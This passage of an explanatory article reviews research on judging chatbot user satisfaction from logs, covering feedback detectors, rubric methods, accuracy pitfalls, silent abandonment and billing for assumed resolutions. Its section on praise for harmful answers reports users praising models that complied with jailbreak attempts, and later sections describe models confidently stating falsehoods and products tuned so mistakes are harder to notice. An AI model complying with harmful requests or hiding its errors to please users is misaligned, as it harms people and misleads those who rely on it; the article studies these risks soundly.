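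Precision would probably be lower still in an ordinary log, where feedback is rarer than in these test conversations and there are more opportunities for false alarms. The software did much better on an easier test, finding 69% of the cases when given only short excerpts that ended in feedback. A developer who tests a detector on such excerpts will therefore overestimate how well it works on whole conversations.

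Don-Yehiya and colleagues had similar trouble with Mixtral, an open model. It flagged 134 passages in their test conversations. Of these, 58 matched the human labels, and Mixtral put only 38 of those 58 in the right category. It never confused praise with complaint, however, so the hard part was deciding whether a message contained feedback at all.

They then ran the software on the whole LMSYS collection, and it labeled 173,859 cases as feedback. If its precision was the same there as in the test (43%), more than half of those cases are not feedback by the researchers' own standard.

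They also tried simpler instructions without any categories. The model picked out 693 passages as informative about satisfaction, and none matched the human labels. It often chose the user's original request, which can't be a reaction to the answer because it comes before it. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help either, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its findings. Both models are weak by the standards of 2026, and a newer one would probably make fewer obvious mistakes. But it couldn't remove the disagreement between human readers, which limits how well any detector can score.

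### Praise for harmful answers

Positive feedback is rare, and it may also be unreliable. Liu and colleagues used their detector to collect 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of the two collections. They scored the prompts with Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

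The researchers read the conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing them. Many of the LMSYS prompts were attempts at jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety rules, and users in these conversations praised the model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. The praise may have been sincere, but training a model to repeat the praised answers would teach it to comply with such requests.

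The problem seems to be worse where people come to test models. Liu and colleagues also scored the prompts for quality, using criteria such as how specific they were and whether they concerned a real-world problem. In LMSYS, prompts that led to praise scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. In WildChat, where people more often had everyday tasks, the averages were 0.33 and 0.31.

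Liu and colleagues give no figure for how much of the praise followed harmful answers. Toxic wording is also a poor measure of harm, since a crude joke can score higher than a polite request for dangerous instructions. The samples also depend on the detector, which was unreliable for praise. In the paper's own test on full conversations, only about a quarter of the messages the detector labelled as positive were positive. The researchers' reading of the conversations is therefore better evidence than the scores.

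Liu and colleagues found little sign of the opposite problem, in which users complain mostly when a model rightly refuses to help. Fewer than 3% of the answers in any group were refusals, and refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise.

### Turning ratings into rubrics

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had a language model derive the kinds of feedback from rated conversations instead of defining them by hand. Their method, Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR), starts with conversations that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over repeated rounds of prompting, GPT-4 extracts the patterns that distinguish the two groups and turns them into written rubrics, one set for satisfaction (SAT) and one for dissatisfaction (DSAT). The model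 can then use the rubrics to score unrated conversations.

A developer can read the criteria and see which ones a conversation met, which is harder with a model that produces only a number. But the criteria come from the minority of users who press rating buttons, so they may not cover how other users express themselves.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the two sets. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, giving a total between −100 and 100. A conversation with no signs of either would score about 0, as would one with equal praise and complaint.

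Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, adapted SPUR's rubrics to WildChat, with nine criteria for SAT and nine for DSAT. GPT-4 applied them to each user message in 148,715 conversations of more than one exchange. It found at least one sign of satisfaction in 3.7% of the conversations and at least one sign of dissatisfaction in 9.1%. (Wang and colleagues gave slightly higher shares, about 5% and 12%, when they used this data for *DRIFT*.)

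Fewer than 6% of the individual messages got either label, yet Liu and colleagues had found feedback in at least 80% of follow-up messages from the same collection. Their sample had only 34 conversations, and GPT-4 misses many signs of dissatisfaction. These limitations may explain part of the difference, but it is so large that the two teams were probably also counting different things. A company that reports the share of dissatisfied users could therefore get very different figures by changing the definition.

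Shi and colleagues had human annotators give a reason for each label. Half of the DSAT labels were for "Revision", where the user asks for a change or keeps asking similar questions. Another 19% were for factual errors, and only 10% were for "Negative Feedback", the category that includes frustration, annoyance and anger. DSAT labels in this data therefore mark revisions more often than frustration, and the user who wanted a label on the y-axis would count as dissatisfied even if they were very happy with the chart.

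The SAT labels are mixed too. Half were for praise and gratitude, but 18% were for "Getting There", defined as cases where the answer is improving but the user is not yet fully satisfied.

### How WildFeedback made its training pairs

Shi and colleagues used these labels to build preference pairs in four steps:

1. They took the conversation up to the answer that had drawn a sign of dissatisfaction, and used it as the prompt.
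2. They marked that answer as the worse one.
3. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, for example short and direct answers.
4. GPT-4 wrote a new answer with this summary as an instruction, and they marked it as the better one.

They also told GPT-4 to make the new answer safe, because some users' preferences were harmful. This produced 20,281 pairs. In other versions of the data, smaller models wrote both answers.

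No user saw the new answers, so the researchers had GPT-4 judge 500 pairs. Without the summary of the user's wishes, GPT-4 didn't reliably pick the supposedly better answer. With the summary, it picked its own new answers in over 70% of cases, but the smaller models' new answers in only about half. The researchers therefore removed the smaller models' pairs that failed the check and kept all of GPT-4's.

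This is a weak test, because the judge checked whether an answer followed the same summary that GPT-4 had used to write it. If the summary was wrong, the answer could pass and still disappoint the user. Suppose someone gets a long essay and writes, "Now give me a two-line version for my boss." If GPT-4 concludes that this user prefers brevity, a model trained on the pair will learn to replace the essay with two lines, although the user wanted both.

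### Why 92% accuracy can be a poor result

Shi and colleagues also tested the labels themselves. Four annotators labelled 50 conversations, with at least two people reading each. Their agreement was 0.70 for SAT and 0.54 for DSAT, so people found dissatisfaction harder to recognise. After the annotators had settled their differences, the researchers compared GPT-4's labels with theirs:

| | SAT | DSAT |
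|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Precision | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| Recall | 73.6% | 48.4% |

An accuracy of 91.7% sounds excellent, but it depends on how rare the label is. Let p be the share of messages that truly deserve a SAT label. GPT-4 misses 26.4% of them, so its misses make up 0.264p of all messages. Its false alarms follow from the precision:

false alarms = 0.736p × (1 / 0.732 − 1) ≈ 0.269p

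Misses and false alarms together come to 0.533p, where p is the share of messages that are SAT. Accuracy is 91.7%, so these errors make up 8.3% of all messages, which gives p ≈ 16%. A program that never assigned a SAT label would therefore miss every satisfied user and still be right about 84% of the time. The same calculation for DSAT gives a share of about 30%, so a program that never detected dissatisfaction would be right about 70% of the time.

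Accuracy is less informative for rarer labels. GPT-4 gave a SAT label to only 1.3% of messages in the full collection, so a program that never used the label would match GPT-4 98.7% of the time, more often than a classifier with 92% accuracy on the same messages.

Precision and recall are more informative, and which matters more depends on the purpose. If the labels are used to build training pairs, the 83% precision for DSAT means that about one in six rejected answers had not drawn a complaint, according to the annotators. If they are used to measure how many users are dissatisfied, the 48% recall is the bigger problem, because GPT-4 missed more than half of the messages that showed dissatisfaction.

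Even these figures may not apply to the full collection. In the test, GPT-4 wrongly labeled about 4% of all messages SAT (0.269 × 16%). That is three times the share of messages labeled SAT, rightly or wrongly, in the full collection, so the 50 test conversations were probably not typical.

Some other tests have the opposite imbalance. *CAUSE*, a study of systems that help with tasks such as bookings, points out that the usual benchmarks consist largely of conversations with satisfied users, so a program can get high accuracy by overlooking dissatisfaction.

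### Does "tell me more" mean curiosity or an incomplete answer?

Someone who writes "tell me more" may be fascinated by the answer or may find it too thin. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, but they place it between praise and the other complaints because the answer was at least on the right track. They also expect such requests to become more common as models improve.

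In the WildFeedback rubrics, "Learning" is a sign of satisfaction and covers users who show curiosity and are pleased with the information. "Insufficient Detail" is a sign of dissatisfaction and covers users who want more specific or useful information than they got. A message like "Tell me more about the second one" could fit either category. The annotators chose "Learning" for 3% of their satisfaction labels and "Insufficient Detail" for 6% of their dissatisfaction labels. Shi and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 confused the two.

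*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Its system, PRAISE, uses GPT-4 to propose short criteria, such as "User requests additional information". A second model writes example messages for each criterion, and the system measures how closely a real message resembles them. A simple statistical model then uses these similarities to predict whether the user is satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. The researchers tested PRAISE on conversations about bookings, travel and films, in which annotators had rated the user's satisfaction.

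The criterion about additional information appears under all three labels. Kim and colleagues list it among their examples of criteria for satisfaction. It is also one of the system's reasons for classing a user as dissatisfied after the assistant offered concert tickets in New York and the user replied that the concert had to be near Seattle. It is the main reason given for classing as neutral a user who had just bought tickets and asked where and when the event would take place. In the film conversations, requests for more details were most typical of neutral users.

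A request for information on its own is therefore little guide to whether a user is satisfied. PRAISE did better by combining up to 50 criteria, but it still classified only 60 to 66% of messages correctly. Labelling every message as satisfied would have been right 40 to 50% of the time, depending on the dataset. SPUR classified 48 to 56% correctly, though the comparison is a little unfair. Kim and colleagues had to add a neutral label to SPUR, and they note that it was designed to judge whole conversations.

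Messages sent out of curiosity are especially hard to label correctly without a neutral option. With a SPUR-style prompt in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), a model lists the SAT and DSAT criteria that a conversation meets, then chooses one of the two labels. It has to label a user who only wants the address of a concert hall as satisfied or dissatisfied. The model also gives a confidence score, which could identify such cases, but only if it judges its own confidence better than Mixtral did.

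A finer scale avoids the forced choice. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Alibaba's Qwen team that scores conversations from 1 to 5. The team developed it partly because a long conversation can mean that the user is either immersed or confused. When a user's behaviour fits more than one score, the scoring instructions are to go by how the conversation ends.

BoRP doesn't ask a model to write down a score. It adds two different prompts to the same conversation, one positive and one negative, and records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, after each:

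difference = state after positive prompt − state after negative prompt

Both prompts follow the same conversation, so the effects of its topic should largely cancel out. A regression trained on 700 conversations labelled by experts then converts the difference into a score. BoRP's agreement with the experts was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3-Max, a larger model that wrote out its scores.

But BoRP learned from the experts' scores, not the users' own. The experts' agreement was above 0.90 after they received a common rubric, which a language model had drafted from extreme examples. Their agreement shows that they applied the rubric consistently, not that the users felt as satisfied as the scores suggest. Sun and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when a conversation has only one exchange and no explicit feedback.

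The wording of a follow-up might help show whether the user is curious or the answer was incomplete, as it helped Hassan and colleagues distinguish exploring from struggling in web searches. In a chat, a follow-up that repeats part of the original request suggests that the answer missed something. One that asks about a detail in the answer is more likely to come from curiosity, though users can also ask because the detail confused them.

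### When coding conversations get long

In programming, a follow-up often reports that the code doesn't work. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 378 multi-turn coding conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. Fixing bugs made up 12 to 15% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, about 26% in those of five turns and 28% in those of six. The share reached 71% in conversations of 14 turns, but there were probably very few of those.

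Estimated satisfaction fell as conversations got longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the model writes code, the user finds a fault and the model tries again. Requests for information also became common in some of the longer conversations. The researchers think these users were mostly rephrasing their questions or looking for alternatives after a poor answer, rather than asking out of curiosity.

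A user who asks for a bug fix may be responding to faulty code in the last answer or bringing broken code of their own. The models failed to follow 62% of requests to fix bugs, compared with 46% of requests for information, according to an automated check. A hard bug may therefore take many turns to fix, and the difficulty of the task could explain both the long conversation and the low satisfaction.

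The satisfaction scores came from a language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, rather than from users. It rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers also looked for positive and negative words in the user's next message. They treated words such as "don't", "no" and "not" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction, but in programming these words are often part of the specification, as in "the function should not return an empty list". Human reviewers agreed with the model's ratings in over 87% of cases, but they also judged from the transcript.

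Long coding conversations probably do contain more struggle, because the rise in bug-fixing doesn't depend on the satisfaction scores. How the users felt is less certain. Some users enjoy working through a problem with a model, and a conversation with ten bug reports may end with a program that runs.

A conversation can also look successful when the result is wrong. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data-analysis assistants, uses SAT and DSAT criteria based on what experts looked for in good and bad conversations. The signs of a good conversation include the assistant explaining its steps, drawing a conclusion from the results, and eventually providing a solution, whether or not it is correct. An assistant that confidently explained a faulty analysis could meet all these criteria, and a user who trusted the explanation would have no reason to complain.

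## What does it mean when a user leaves without a word?

Software that looks for complaints needs a message to read, and users often leave without replying. Most WildChat conversations end with the chatbot's first answer. The user may have got what they wanted, given up, or believed a false answer. Search companies faced this problem much earlier, because they tended to treat a search without a click as a failure.

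### Searches that end on the results page

Someone who searches for "weather New York" can read the forecast on the results page and leave without clicking or searching again. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, call this good abandonment, meaning that the results page met the user's need.

The three Google researchers drew random samples of abandoned searches from one week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. They counted a search as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. The samples contained 3,600 searches from the United States, China and Japan, half of them from phones. The researchers first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could answer it. If so, they checked whether the page Google had returned did. An ideal page could have answered "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", but the page Google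 returned didn't give the fare.

The table shows the share of abandoned searches that passed the first test, including doubtful cases:

| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits. Google's page clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on phones and 56% on computers. Multiplying the averages gives good abandonment for roughly a third of abandoned searches on phones and a seventh on computers. A team that treated every abandoned search as a failure would be wrong about many of them, especially on phones.

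Li and colleagues had to guess what each searcher wanted, and they give an example of how such guesses go wrong. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams. He only wanted to know which university it was, and he found the answer on the results page. Under the study's rules, he would have classified his own query as a search for a website, which a results page can't satisfy.

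People may also stop asking for things that a product does badly. In China, searches for local businesses made up 26% of potentially good abandonments on computers, the largest group, but less than 3% on phones. Google's results for these searches were often poor, and Li and colleagues suggest that phone users may have stopped making them after earlier disappointments. Searches that people no longer make would not appear in a log of abandoned searches.

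A chatbot normally puts its whole answer on the screen, so a user who leaves without replying is even less surprising than a searcher who doesn't click. But when the user says nothing more, basic outcomes remain unknown. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines 67 cases in which people got buying advice from an AI. In 49 of them, the user sent no further message about the purchase. In the other 18, no user said whether they had bought anything. One rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance, but may have booked something else. A company would be wrong to conclude from the lack of reported purchases that nobody bought anything, just as it would be wrong to conclude from a lack of complaints that the chatbot never failed.

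### Failures that users don't mention

Finding failures without relying on complaints requires judging the answers directly. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 do this for 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They excluded conversations that began with an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable.

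The model labeled 62,557 conversations, or 63%, as containing some kind of failure. Of these, 12% were visible, meaning the user reacted, for example by correcting the answer or repeating the request. Another 79% were invisible, and 9% were mixed, because the user objected to one problem and missed or ignored another. If these labels are right, a company that looks only for complaints would overlook about four out of five failed conversations.

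Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, and a conversation can belong to several. The table describes four of them, with invented examples:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the need unmet and doesn't say so | Someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets general advice about formulas and leaves |
| Silent mismatch | The answer serves a different goal but is plausible enough to pass | Someone wants a speech for a colleague's retirement and gets one that suits a close friend |
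| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | The model invents a museum's opening hours and the user thanks it |
| Death spiral | The model keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections | Someone asks three times for a shorter text and gets the same length each time |

The walkaway was the most common pattern. The walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap each occurred more often than visible failures. The death spiral was rare. Users do protest in a death spiral, so many death spirals presumably come from the mixed group.

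Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. A team that used complaints to decide which of its chatbot's skills to improve might therefore spend too much time on code.

The 79% depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message and had no later one in which to complain, so nearly any failure there has to count as invisible. In conversations with several turns, the invisible share fell to 50%. The figures still imply that single exchanges account for most of the invisible failures, contrary to what Potts and Sudhof conclude from that drop. The entire sample contained only 13,189 visible or mixed failures, and these made up half of the failures in longer conversations, so those conversations can't have contained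 many more than 13,189 invisible ones. The remaining 36,000 or so, almost three quarters of all invisible failures, came from single exchanges.

The 50% figure is a better measure of how often people keep quiet, since everyone in that group wrote at least one more message. It may still be too low for users in general, because some of the group wrote again to complain.

The original answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also sent 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The starting point is uncertain, though, because the figures for the full sample imply that at least 57% of single exchanges failed. The estimate seems to vary a good deal between samples.

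The same three types of failure remained the most common. Potts and Sudhof also report that the great majority of the remaining failures are invisible, but the rerun could hardly have shown anything else, because no user saw the new answers. The rerun is good evidence that models now fail less often on these requests. Finding out whether today's users are more likely to notice a failure would take new conversations.

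### Do the annotators agree about the conversations?

All these labels come from language models. Potts and Sudhof checked them by comparing how two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled 10,000 conversations using three procedures. In the first, each model read the conversation. In the second, each model instead read a short summary listing the signals, such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration", that three models had already found in the conversation, and whether those three models agreed. In the third, each model read both the summary and the conversation.

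The table shows the chance-corrected agreement between the two models:

| What the two models read | Visible, invisible, mixed or no failure | Walkaway | Confidence trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Summary only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Potts and Sudhof chose the summaries because they produced the highest agreement between annotators. But the summary settles most of the difficult questions before the annotators start, which makes them more likely to agree. Any mistake in the summary also affects both of them. Their agreement therefore mainly shows that they draw the same conclusions from the same list of signals.

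The signals themselves were less reliable. When models tagged conversations separately, their agreement was only 0.49 on whether there was a factual error and 0.46 on whether the model in the conversation was falsely confident. These two signals nearly define a confidence trap, so the 0.92 for that type is weak evidence that the user got a wrong answer.

The walkaway has the biggest gap. Reading the conversations alone, the two models gave the same verdict on it only 49% of the time. This is not surprising, since a walkaway is defined by the absence of a signal. The annotator has to decide that the answer fell short and that the user left because of it, but somebody who copies half of a mediocre answer into an email and closes the window leaves the same log as somebody who gives up. Like Li and colleagues, the annotator can judge whether the answer could have met a typical need, but not whether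 it met this user's.

Many walkaways may therefore be cases of good abandonment with an imperfect answer. The opposite error is also possible, because an annotator can overlook a subtle mistake just as the user did. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can find the failures in WildChat because it is much more capable than the models that wrote the answers. Their argument is reasonable for the original conversations, but it doesn't apply to the rerun, where Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of similar models. The failure rate could have fallen partly because Opus 4.6 missed mistakes that it and similar models make.

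These objections weaken the exact percentages more than the broad finding. Even the annotators who read only the conversations agreed fairly well on which ones had visible failures (0.54), and users often overlook or ignore mistakes, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues also noted. But without the users' own judgement, it would be unwise to tell a company that 79% of its failures are silent.

### Why skilled users may complain more

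Some users are more likely than others to say that an answer is wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied this in *A paradox of AI fluency*, using about 27,000 conversations from WildChat-4.8M, roughly 1,000 for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how fluently the user worked with the AI, on a scale from minimal to high. The failure labels came from the two-stage method described above. For most of the analysis, the researchers removed two large groups of near-identical conversations, which left 20,969.

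They found failures in 64% of the conversations with high fluency and 24% of those with minimal fluency. Of the failures, 59% were visible in the high group and 12% in the minimal group. In 100 conversations of each kind, that comes to:

| | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 64 | 24 |
| Visible | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible | 14 | 21 |
| Mixed | 12 | Under 1 |

A company that counted only visible failures would conclude that its service was 13 times worse for fluent users, even though they had fewer than three times as many failures. If it counted only the failures that users didn't mention, fluent users would seem to get better service.

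Fluent users also asked for harder things, with tasks averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the minimal group. When Potts and Sudhof used regression models to compare conversations of similar length, complexity and subject, each step up in fluency raised the odds of success by about 12% and doubled the odds that a failure was visible. Each extra point of complexity lowered the odds that a failure was visible by about 37%, perhaps because mistakes in complex work are harder to spot.

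But the link between fluency and complaints partly follows from how fluency was labeled. The annotator counted refining a request over several messages as a sign of fluency and passively accepting answers as a sign of its absence, so a user who says "no, that's the wrong year" may be rated more fluent for having said it. This also helps to explain why fluent users seem to have more failures, since somebody who gets a perfect answer at once has nothing to correct and less chance to appear fluent. Each rating describes a single conversation, and the same person might argue with the model about a contract but accept its recipe without comment.

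A better test would measure people's skill separately, for example with a questionnaire, before looking at their complaints. Potts and Sudhof could not do this because WildChat's users were anonymous. Their results still give a company good reason not to assume that its service is worst where users complain most. The users who complain most may be persistent people with hard problems, many of whom end up with something useful. If the company tunes its product to reduce complaints, it will mostly serve these users, and it could also reduce complaints by making mistakes harder to notice.

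### Departures counted as resolved cases

In customer service, a company may have to pay when a customer leaves without a word. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells a bot called Fin and usually charges $0.99 for each case that Fin resolves. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for Intercom's business clients, that a resolution can be confirmed or assumed. It is confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped" after Fin's last answer, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. The customer has 24 hours to ask, according to Fin's pricing page.

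Both pages address the case of a frustrated customer who leaves after Fin's answer. Intercom counts this as an assumed resolution and charges for it. Like Chai's no-retry rule, this method counts an answer that drove somebody away as a good one.

Exceptions to the rule remove some of the clearest errors. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person, if the customer leaves before getting an answer, or if Fin's last message was a question. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But Sher describes one case in which a conversation can count as resolved after the customer asks for a person. If the client has set Fin to collect information before the handover and the customer stops responding at that point, Intercom still charges.

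Intercom's reports give clients a separate rate for each of the two kinds of resolution, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent reporting*. The confirmed rate is cautious, because many satisfied customers don't say thank you, and the combined rate is generous. The true resolution rate probably lies between them.

Zendesk, a competitor, has a stricter written rule. Its *About automated resolutions for AI agents* requires 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation that the bot's response was relevant. This should exclude answers that missed the subject, but a relevant answer can still be wrong, and a customer can easily call someone else for help during those 72 hours.

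Some of Intercom's clients have raised this problem on the company's forum. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) calls silence an unsafe indicator and asks for a report on customers who open a new conversation soon after an assumed resolution. A later post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), asks about customers who return through another channel. Intercom's refund depends on the customer reopening the same conversation, so someone who gives up on Fin and telephones instead could still be counted as resolved.

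### What silent customers did next

The closest independent evidence on these departures concerns human agents. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who wrote a message while waiting in a chat queue and then wrote nothing once an agent replied. Some had read the reply and were content, while others had left before it came. The two groups look identical in a log without the text, and as far as the researchers know, all companies count both as served. Across 17 companies, an average of 22% of conversations fit this pattern, ranging from 3% to 70%.

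The team then examined about 332,000 conversations from one American telecommunications company in May 2017. The company knew that 5.1% of its customers had abandoned the queue, because they had closed the chat. Another 24.4% were uncertain. The researchers read 650 of the uncertain conversations and trained a classifier on most of them, using the words in the messages, the waiting time and similar features. It labelled 51.8% of the uncertain customers as having left:

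true abandonment = 5.1% + (0.518 × 24.4%) ≈ 17.7%

This is about three and a half times the company's own figure. The classifier made mistakes, but the result doesn't depend much on it. In the conversations the researchers read, 47% of the customers had left, which would give a figure of about 16.7%. The silent customers had also waited longer. Including them raises the average wait before abandoning the queue from the company's estimate of 7.3 minutes to 15.9 minutes.

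At this company, a customer's silence was almost no help in judging whether they had been served. The figure can't be applied to bots, because these customers left when nobody had answered yet, and bots answer at once. Intercom would not count these customers as resolved. But the same error can occur with bots. A company that assumes silent users were served will overestimate how many it served, and it can't detect the mistake from its own figures.

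Customer surveys suggest that automated help often fails to resolve the issue. Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023. While seeking help, 73% had used self-service, but only 14% of issues were fully resolved there. Even among issues that customers called "very simple", only 36% were. In an earlier Gartner survey (2020), 13% of customers found a solution wholly in self-service. Self-service includes help pages and account menus as well as bots, and the newer survey predates most current bots, so these figures can't show how many of Fin's assumed resolutions are false. But they make it doubtful that people who leave an automated service usually have what they came for.

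Public agencies have a similar gap in their figures. The US Social Security Administration reported that it served 68 million callers in the 2025 fiscal year. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation handled about 35 million of them and employees about 33 million. In a survey after the call, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but the agency offered the survey only to callers who had spoken to an employee.

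If the 87% holds for every call that an employee took, the agency resolved between 42% of all calls, if automation resolved none of its own, and 94%, if automation resolved all of them. The survey can't narrow this range. The auditors recalculated the agency's figures for how many calls automation handled and found them accurate, but they didn't check how many of those callers it had helped.

One caller, a former employee of the agency, told KFF Health News that its phone bot kept giving generic answers to his unusual question about overpayments. He reached a person only after the bot seemed to malfunction. If he had hung up earlier, the agency might have counted him as served, because it records a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller gave no response and completed no task.

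Canada's tax agency reported that 77% of its callers were satisfied. Daily Hive's *Canadians calling CRA face delays, often given wrong info, auditor general finds* quotes the auditor general, who found that this rate came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who never reached an agent. Complaints about the service had risen 145% in three years.

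## How can a satisfaction measure be tested?

A satisfaction measure based on conversation logs can have a gap like the one in the Canadian tax agency's survey. The most direct test is to pick conversations at random, including ones the user left without comment, ask the users whether they got what they needed, and compare their answers with the labels the company had assigned.

The sample must contain enough dissatisfied users. If 15% of users are dissatisfied, 400 replies will include only about 60 from them. If the company's software detected half of those 60, the margin of error on its detection rate would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 2,600 replies in total.

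Many people ignore surveys, so the company should also check whether those who replied behaved like those who didn't. If most people who ignored the survey left after one answer and most who replied did not, the replies provide little evidence about users who leave quickly. A survey also can't identify users who are satisfied with a false answer, because it relies on their own judgement.

### How well can outsiders judge someone else's satisfaction?

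Surveys interrupt people, so many researchers use outside judges instead. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. For 45 days, 51 university students and staff brought their own questions to a chat, where another 25 people played an AI assistant and looked up the answers. After each conversation, the users rated every answer and the whole conversation on a five-point scale.

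Outsiders in groups of three then read conversations and tried to rate them as the user would. Where they disagreed, they reread the conversation, then saw each other's ratings, and finally met to discuss it. The table treats the top two grades as one, because outsiders often confused them:

| Stage | Chance-corrected agreement among outsiders | Conversations where they matched the user |
|---|---|---|
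| First ratings | 0.12 | 61.6% |
| After rereading | 0.33 | 61.6% |
| After seeing each other's ratings | 0.48 | 64.2% |
| After discussion | 0.99 | 62.9% |

By the end, the outsiders agreed almost perfectly with each other but matched the user hardly more often than at the start. They had settled on a common standard that differed from the user's. The experts who scored conversations for BoRP may have done the same.

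Agreement among judges is more informative when they reach it independently. When all three outsiders gave the same first rating (satisfied or dissatisfied), the user agreed with them in 91% of conversations. When they split two to one, the user sided with the minority in 36%. A company could use independent judges for the conversations where they all agree and survey users only about the rest.

In 33 conversations, the outsiders' rating differed from the user's by at least two grades, and in 29 of these the outsiders overestimated the user's satisfaction. Eight users found the answers too short, three found them too long, two disliked the wait, and one objected to an aggressive tone. The outsiders may have been more lenient partly because they didn't have to wait for the answers or use them.

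Chu and colleagues also took pairs of conversations by the same person, one satisfying and one not, and tried to identify the better one. The person's own ratings of the individual answers picked it out 86% of the time. The outsiders' ratings of the same answers managed only 65%, when guessing would get 50%. A more elaborate model reached 70% by also using the point at which the user stopped. It assumes that people continue only while they still have patience and are not yet satisfied:

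chance of continuing = patience × (1 − satisfaction)

Patience and satisfaction are both probabilities here. Someone with patience 0.9 and satisfaction 0.3 has a 63% chance of continuing, and so does someone with patience 0.7 and satisfaction 0.1. The decision to continue can't distinguish these two people, so the model also needs the ratings and lengths of the answers.

Satisfying conversations in this study were longer, averaging 3.15 answers compared with 2.62 in the others. But estimated satisfaction fell with length in the coding conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. A company therefore can't assume that either pattern holds for its own product.

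### Do language models judge any better?

Models also have trouble predicting individual ratings. For the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, planned recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with an AI assistant. They rated 8,060 answers from 1 to 5. About 16% of the answers got a 3 or less, which the researchers counted as dissatisfied. The researchers then tested several ways of predicting 6,474 of these ratings, using the small open model Qwen3-8B wherever a method needed a language model:

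| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the conversation | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Model applies SPUR-style rubrics | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Reuse the user's rating of a similar earlier answer | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Model also has a summary of the user's earlier ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

If 16% of answers are dissatisfying, a program that flagged every answer would get an F1 score of about 0.27. The model that used only the conversation scored lower.

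Reusing a user's old rating, without judging the new answer, gave a higher correlation than any judge without information about the user. Ratings evidently depend a lot on each person's habits, since some people give a 4 where others give a 3. The best method had the model summarise what separated a 3 from a 4 for each user, then adjusted the predicted scores so that their spread matched the user's earlier ratings.

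A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, raised the correlation to 0.42 in a test on 20 of the users. That still accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings (0.42²). The researchers then used the Qwen3-8B version to compare unrated answers from newer models, but they recommend such scores only for screening models before a study with real users.

### Making the product worse on purpose

A company can also test a measure by giving a small random group of users a version of the product that it knows to be worse. A sound measure of satisfaction must fall for that group. Query counts fail this test, as the Bing bug showed by accident, and sessions per user falls only after a delay.

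The users have to be able to notice the change. If a chatbot starts giving slightly wrong dates, people may remain just as satisfied, and an accurate measure of satisfaction would stay level. The company should therefore survey some of the affected users to confirm that their satisfaction fell.

Passing one such test is not enough. On Chai, delaying each answer by a second made conversations shorter, so conversation length would have passed a test based on delays. Yet choosing a reward rule by conversation length would have favoured the one that did least for retention. A company would need to try several kinds of fault, such as slow answers, answers to the wrong question and answers that leave something out.

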